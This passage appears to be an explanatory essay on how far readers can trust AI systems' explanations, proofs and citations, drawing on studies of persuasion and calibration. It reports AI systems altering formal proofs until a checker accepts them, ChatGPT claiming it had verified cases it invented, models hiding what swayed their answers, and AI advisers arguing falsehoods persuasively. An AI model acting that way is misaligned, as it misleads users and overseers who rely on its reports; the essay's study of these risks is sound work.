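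Another problem is that a reader who studies the written proof because Lean has approved "the proof" may be learning an argument that no program has checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when an AI system turns a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until the checker accepts it. The code then proves the theorem, but the written proof may still contain a gap. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Asher found milder differences in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some intermediate results don't match the papers they come from, though none of the differences he investigated turned out to be a mathematical error.

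Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than problems computers provably cannot solve. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one theorem with its formal version and seeing that they match.

### Whether it matters who wrote the argument

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in July 2026 that an author's identity is usually relevant even when a hearer judges an argument on its merits. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his explanation of why he doesn't want to receive AI-written emails about philosophy and thinks journals should reject AI-written papers. In his view, knowing that an expert wrote a text gives a reader more reason to think its argument is worth considering than knowing that a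 language model wrote it, "even if the text is exactly the same". He calls this evidence about evidence. Publication in a reputable journal is evidence of the same kind, because it shows that several experts thought the reasoning was good.

Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever gives it. But he argues that readers have limited time and limited ability to judge details outside their own specialities, so they have to decide what to read and how much to check. An ideal reader who could settle every question about premises, support and omissions wouldn't need to know who the author was, but Nadia can't settle those questions for three statements about lithium.

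The arithmetic of checking supports him more than one might expect. Suppose again that a reader judges each of 20 steps correctly 98% of the time, and that she has accepted all of them. The chance that all 20 are sound is about 99.6% if the author gets one step in a hundred wrong, but only about 90% if the author gets one in five wrong. The text and the care with which she read it could be the same in both cases.

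But this doesn't show that a human name should count for more than a machine's. Schwitzgebel's argument depends on his claim that human experts think "differently and better" than language models. One reader of the Daily Nous post, Matt, doubted both parts of that claim. Whether it holds probably varies with the subject. Since GPT-6 Astra has been right where specialists in theoretical physics were wrong, a physicist might reasonably give the model's name some weight. Another reader, Matthew Braham, asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be worth reading. Four months later an AI produced one, and mathematicians spent a day checking it despite its origin.

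Who wrote a paper may still matter after it is published. Dale Miller suggested that once the journal *Ethics* has accepted a paper, it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. A logician replied that papers in top journals vary widely in quality, and that authors have usually thought about their subject for longer than any referee has.

An author's identity also affects whether a reader keeps going when an argument gets difficult. One commenter had given Claude some half-written papers to continue and sometimes couldn't follow its reasoning. The commenter had always assumed that difficult passages by human authors made sense and were worth the effort, but didn't have that confidence in Claude. If Nadia reaches a step she can't follow, she has to decide whether she is missing something or the argument is flawed before she knows whether to spend another hour on it, and she has little to go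 on except her opinion of the source.

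## How much the reasons should raise trust in the answer

Ruth can't judge the argument about her kidneys, but she can see that the system gave one. She might think that a system that can name a mechanism and sound like a pharmacist is probably right about the advice too. This would be indirect justification in Goldman's sense, and it doesn't require the system to understand anything. A falling barometer is a sign of rain in the same way. But a sign is useful only if it seldom appears without the thing it is supposed to indicate, so Ruth needs to know how often wrong answers come with good-sounding reasons.

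### Convincing reasons as evidence

Suppose Ruth asks the system 1,000 questions about medicines, and it answers 800 correctly. Before reading any reasons, she should be 80% confident in each answer. Suppose also that she finds the reasons convincing for 95% of the right answers. How much a convincing reason should reassure her depends on how many of the 200 wrong answers also come with convincing reasons. The table compares two possibilities, using invented numbers.

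| | 90% of wrong answers come with convincing reasons | 20% of wrong answers come with convincing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with convincing reasons | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong answers with convincing reasons | 180 | 40 |
| Chance that an answer with convincing reasons is right | about 81% | 95% |
| Chance that an answer without convincing reasons is right | about 67% | 20% |

Statisticians describe the difference with a likelihood ratio, the share of right answers that show the sign (here, a convincing reason) divided by the share of wrong answers that show it. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, in one case and 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, in the other. Multiplying the original odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of one would leave them unchanged. Ruth starts with odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is right, and a convincing reason raises them to about 4.2 to 1 in the first case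 and 19 to 1 in the second.

The bottom row of the table shows that an unconvincing reason can be informative even when a convincing one isn't. If the system gives a good explanation for nearly every answer, another one should hardly reassure Ruth, but she should worry if it can't produce one.

The ratio also depends on the reader. Suppose the system had told both women that ibuprofen was safe because the liver removes lithium. Ruth might well have believed it, but Nadia would have rejected it because she knows that lithium leaves through the kidneys. Fewer wrong answers come with reasons that convince Nadia, so when she is convinced, that can be stronger evidence that the answer is right.

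### One process for the answer and its reasons

Among people, a good explanation is often a fairly strong sign of competence. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, draws on a distinction between talking like an expert and having the expert's knowledge. Some people can talk like a physicist without knowing much physics, but most who learn to do so pick up some physics along the way, so an expert style is some reason to believe a human writer. Language models learn that style from an enormous amount of expert text, so Magnus argues that their style is no indication that their claims are true.

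The problem is worse when the same process produces both the answer and the reasons. If the system has picked up the false idea that the liver removes lithium, it may answer wrongly and give an explanation that fits the wrong answer. If it settles on an answer before it writes the explanation, it will produce reasons for that answer, whatever it is. The hint tests showed that models can do this without mentioning what swayed them. In either case, the fit between answer and explanation shows only that both came from the same process. Carol's NHS page is better evidence because a mistake by the system wouldn't change the page.

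Training may also push the ratio towards one. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The readers, mostly other AI models, judged each answer with and without its explanation. The researchers followed a small open model through its training, including a stage that adjusts a model towards responses people prefer. Some wrong answers to school arithmetic problems fooled the readers when no explanation was given. Explanations enabled the readers to catch about 72% of these errors before the preference stage, but only about 60% after it. The researchers suggest that the training made all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

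They also compared seven models and found that the most accurate ones tended to have the least helpful explanations. Selection may partly explain this. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes may be subtle ones that any reader would find hard to spot. Less informative explanations also don't make a strong model a worse source. If a system is right 95% of the time, Ruth can be 95% confident in its answer even if its reasons are no guide at all. She can be equally confident in a system that is right 80% of the time if it gives her a convincing reason and is 4.75 times as likely to give one when it is right as when it is wrong.

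### What explanations do to readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and an explanation they couldn't easily check, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers to trust, but the models' explanations mostly failed to convey it.

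In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers selected the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal probability, people's ratings were closer to the truth, although their own answers to the questions didn't improve. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Zhu and colleagues tried a similar remedy on other models and gained very little from it, because those models often failed to detect their own errors.

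Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, provide figures that can replace Ruth's invented ones. They gave high school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam for engineering students, with an AI's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation, and three of the groups are most relevant here:

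- People who saw only the answer accepted about 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones.
- People who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 75% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones.
- People who saw arguments both for and against it accepted about 68% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones.

The likelihood ratios are about 1.14, 1.28 and 1.44. If Ruth were like these readers and started at 80%, being convinced of an answer should raise her confidence to about 82% if she saw only the answer, 84% if she also read an argument for it, and 85% if she read arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues describe the one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative. That is slightly too harsh, since the share of correct judgments rose from 53.8% to 58.3%, but each group made only about 200 judgments, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

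People's agreement was an even poorer guide to whether the AI was right when the questions were misleading. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An explanation raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. With or without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, so on these questions their agreement was, if anything, a sign that the AI was wrong.

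Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations written to defend falsehoods. They had GPT-3, an early language model, complete sentences beginning "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" for the same news headlines, and kept the best results. GPT-3 could argue either side of a headline, so the fact that it produced an argument was little evidence of which side was right. In the experiment, 589 people rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after hearing from an AI. When the AI called a false headline true without an explanation, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. When the AI called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

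Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. If people's ratings were already roughly right, honest explanations had less room to change them, so this result may not mean that falsehoods make better arguments. For false headlines, deceptive explanations were less effective when the stated reason wouldn't have supported the conclusion even if it were true.

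The pattern was different for moral advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports an experiment in which 663 people considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to someone online for $300. An AI adviser always recommended the selfish option. Some people read good reasons for it, while others read only the recommendation and a restatement of the situation. The two versions were about equally persuasive, although people could tell that one contained better reasons. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. They moved about seven points away from the advice on a 100-point scale, roughly as far as the bare recommendation had moved people towards it.

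Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the recommendation unless something in it looks wrong. This is close to what the bottom row of Ruth's table recommends, which is to give more weight to a bad reason than to a good one. It is unclear why good reasons made no difference here when explanations did in the experiments on factual questions. Length might be part of the reason, since the advice without reasons was padded to match the rest. But Landes and colleagues cite a study by Krügel and colleagues in which adding a short justification to a simple recommendation also made no difference. Perhaps people already know the main considerations in a dilemma about an uncle and a laptop, but learn something new from an explanation of a factual answer.

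Most of these experiments included far more wrong answers than a good chatbot gives, or used deliberately difficult questions. They are evidence of how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones, but not of how often people are misled in daily life.

### Sources that a reader can open

The system could have supported its advice by linking to a source, the FDA's label, instead of giving a consideration about the kidneys. Ruth needs to know some pharmacology to assess the consideration, but she can find out whether the label warns about ibuprofen and lithium just by reading it.

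Kim and colleagues tested this difference in the same experiment by adding three clickable links to some answers. Without an explanation, the links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and cut agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. When people saw both links and an explanation, they agreed with 76.9% of the wrong answers, so the explanation undid most of the benefit.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to click. The links were also unusually good, since the researchers had checked that all of them were real and relevant and found that they tended to be accurate.

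A chatbot can make up both its citations and its claim to have checked them. Magnus recalls two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the decisions existed, it answered that a second check had found them in legal databases, although it could not consult any. Searching for the cases directly would have exposed the problem at once.

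A citation can also lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of popular AI search engines in which people frequently found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. That evaluation is too old to show how common the problem is in 2026. The lithium case shows how easily a reader could miss an unsupported claim. If the system had cited the NHS page for its sentence about the kidneys, Ruth would have found ibuprofen on the list and probably been satisfied, although the entry doesn't mention the kidneys.

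A link that Ruth doesn't open only makes an answer look reliable, since a system could attach one to a wrong answer too. If she opens it and reads the official label, she has much better evidence, because few wrong answers about medicines match an official label.

### The usual tests of a source

Style is only one of the ways people judge what they read online. Magnus considers four others and argues that all of them work badly with chatbots:

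- **Authority.** People trust an established source more than a shady one. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority, because it models only what people say and has no independent connection to what they are talking about.
- **Plausible content.** This can rule answers out. ChatGPT once told Magnus that something called the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after James, Popper and Lewis. But plausibility is a weak reason to accept an answer, since a chatbot may present a guess in the same way as a fact.
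- **Calibration.** A reader can test a source on what she already knows and then trust it on the rest. ChatGPT gave Magnus good answers about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and terrible ones about that thesis, which is closely related to it.
- **Sampling.** A reader can consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Several chatbots are little better than one, and a reader who also consults traditional sources may not need the chatbot.

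The argument about authority is the most dated. Magnus used ChatGPT 3.5. In the preeclampsia experiment, a model's answer depended on an internal representation of the condition, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that chatbots model only talk. The point about sampling also doesn't show that chatbots are useless to someone who checks them. Carol, for example, might never have looked at the NHS page if the system hadn't warned her.

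The argument about calibration is more persuasive. A human expert's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. The reader has less reason to assume this of a chatbot, because the questions she can check are often ones that many people have written about. Good results with common drugs are therefore a poor guide to rare combinations. Companies also keep changing their systems, so last year's results may not apply to this year's version.

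Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, add that users can't inspect a chatbot's data or algorithm, and that its smooth conversation may encourage them to trust it more than it deserves.

### If persuasive arguments no longer favour the truth

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that the problem could extend to arguments in general. The paper predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and considers it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. If so, the prevalence of their arguments would give people undercutting defeaters for beliefs they form through argument. An undercutting defeater removes the support a reason gave without showing that the conclusion is false. Suppose a nurse gets a temperature reading of 39.5 degrees for a patient, then learns that the thermometer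 has been stuck there all week. The patient may still have a fever, but the reading is no longer a reason to think so.

On this view, someone who finds an argument convincing may be in the nurse's position. Normally, an argument's surviving her scrutiny is some evidence that it is good, because bad arguments fail more often than good ones. If a system can make bad arguments survive just as often, the likelihood ratio falls to one. This would affect Nadia as well as Ruth, because Nadia relies on her own judgment of whether the reasons support the answer, and a skilled enough persuader could convince her of a connection that isn't there.

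In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the AI advisers which answer to argue for. These advisers generally had little advantage when they argued for the truth, except among people who were already very confident in their own answer, where the advantage was clear. In one of the four experiments, people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

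But the students in a trial run scored 47% on these questions, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Few of them knew enough to resist a bad argument, so the results don't show that experts would do equally badly in their own fields. The existence of persuasive falsehoods also doesn't defeat every belief based on an argument. A shopkeeper can go on accepting banknotes after hearing that one in a million is forged, but not after hearing that half are. How much support an argument loses depends on what share of the persuasive arguments a person meets are false, and the forecast of pervasive defeat holds only if that share is large.

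The defeaters in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* are supposed to come from conditions that the paper predicts for the future, so a person could have good reason to accept the forecast before it comes true. This weakens another possible objection, that the paper is itself an argument and anyone it convinces should therefore distrust that conviction.

*Sophistry on steroids?* (2025) holds that some worries about persuasive AI may be overblown. Its main concern is that a few powerful actors might dominate the "marketplace of arguments", its term for the stock of arguments people use to discuss important issues. This could make defeaters harder to avoid. If most of the arguments Ruth hears come from a handful of systems, the agreement among those arguments will be weak evidence that their conclusion is right, even if she hears them from many different people.

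### Track records, checks and reasons that are easy to test

A track record is a good defence because it doesn't depend on whether an explanation persuades anyone. Suppose Ruth has found 97 of the system's 100 answers right, and its reasons, including the sentence about her kidneys, turn out to be no evidence that its answers are right. She can still be about 97% confident in the next answer of the same kind. She could also use the record to estimate the likelihood ratio by noting which wrong answers came with convincing reasons, but three wrong answers are far too few for a useful estimate.

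However, people need to find out whether earlier answers were right to learn which advisers to trust. Jones and colleagues had some AI advisers always argue for the right answer and others always argue for the wrong one. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the helpful advisers 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. When people didn't see it, the unhelpful advisers persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38%. Patients often can't find out whether advice was right, because someone who follows the advice to avoid ibuprofen never learns what would have happened if she had taken it.

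A good record can also make a later falsehood more dangerous. In one conversation that Jones and colleagues reproduce, an AI gave a participant four right answers in a row, then talked them out of a fifth right answer. And people may ignore a bad record even when they notice it. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated an adviser as less trustworthy after it gave them poor advice, but its next piece of moral advice persuaded them just as much.

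An independent check works in the same way as a record, because the chatbot's eloquence doesn't change what the NHS page says. A second AI is a weaker check, and asking it to assess the first one's explanation may make it weaker still. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges assessed answers to questions about images. Some answers came with coherent explanations that didn't necessarily match the picture, and these could mislead the judges. Ruth would do better to ask the second system her question without showing it the first answer.

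Zhu and colleagues had a model compare an answer to a mathematics problem with several alternative responses and rewrite the explanation to point out any disagreements. This helped readers judge the answers, but it didn't reliably help with factual questions. Explanations for those questions improved only when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. Rewriting explanations in a clearer or simpler style didn't reliably help with either kind of question.

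Reasons that are easy to test offer the best protection where they exist. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive the system is, so an invalid proof passes only if it happens to exploit a bug, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did. Suppose that 95% of a system's valid proofs pass the checker and only one invalid proof in a thousand does. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 950 and should raise confidence in a proof from 80% to more than 99.9%.

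Outside mathematics, a person usually has to test the reasons, and people often don't. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the AI's wrong answer about Brazil gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. A reader could see from these figures that Brazil has about half the total, not two thirds. Three of the wrong answers contained contradictions like this, and people still agreed with them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

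Misleading arguments are hardest to guard against on moral questions. The man with the laptop has no answer key to check afterwards, so an AI adviser can't build up a record of right answers as it can with drug interactions. Other people can tell him what they think he owes his uncle, but they may disagree for reasons as hard to test as the AI's. If he finds an AI's argument for taking the extra $100 convincing, he can look for a bad step or ask for the best argument on the other side. Beyond that, he has to rely on his own judgment, which a very persuasive system might already have misled.
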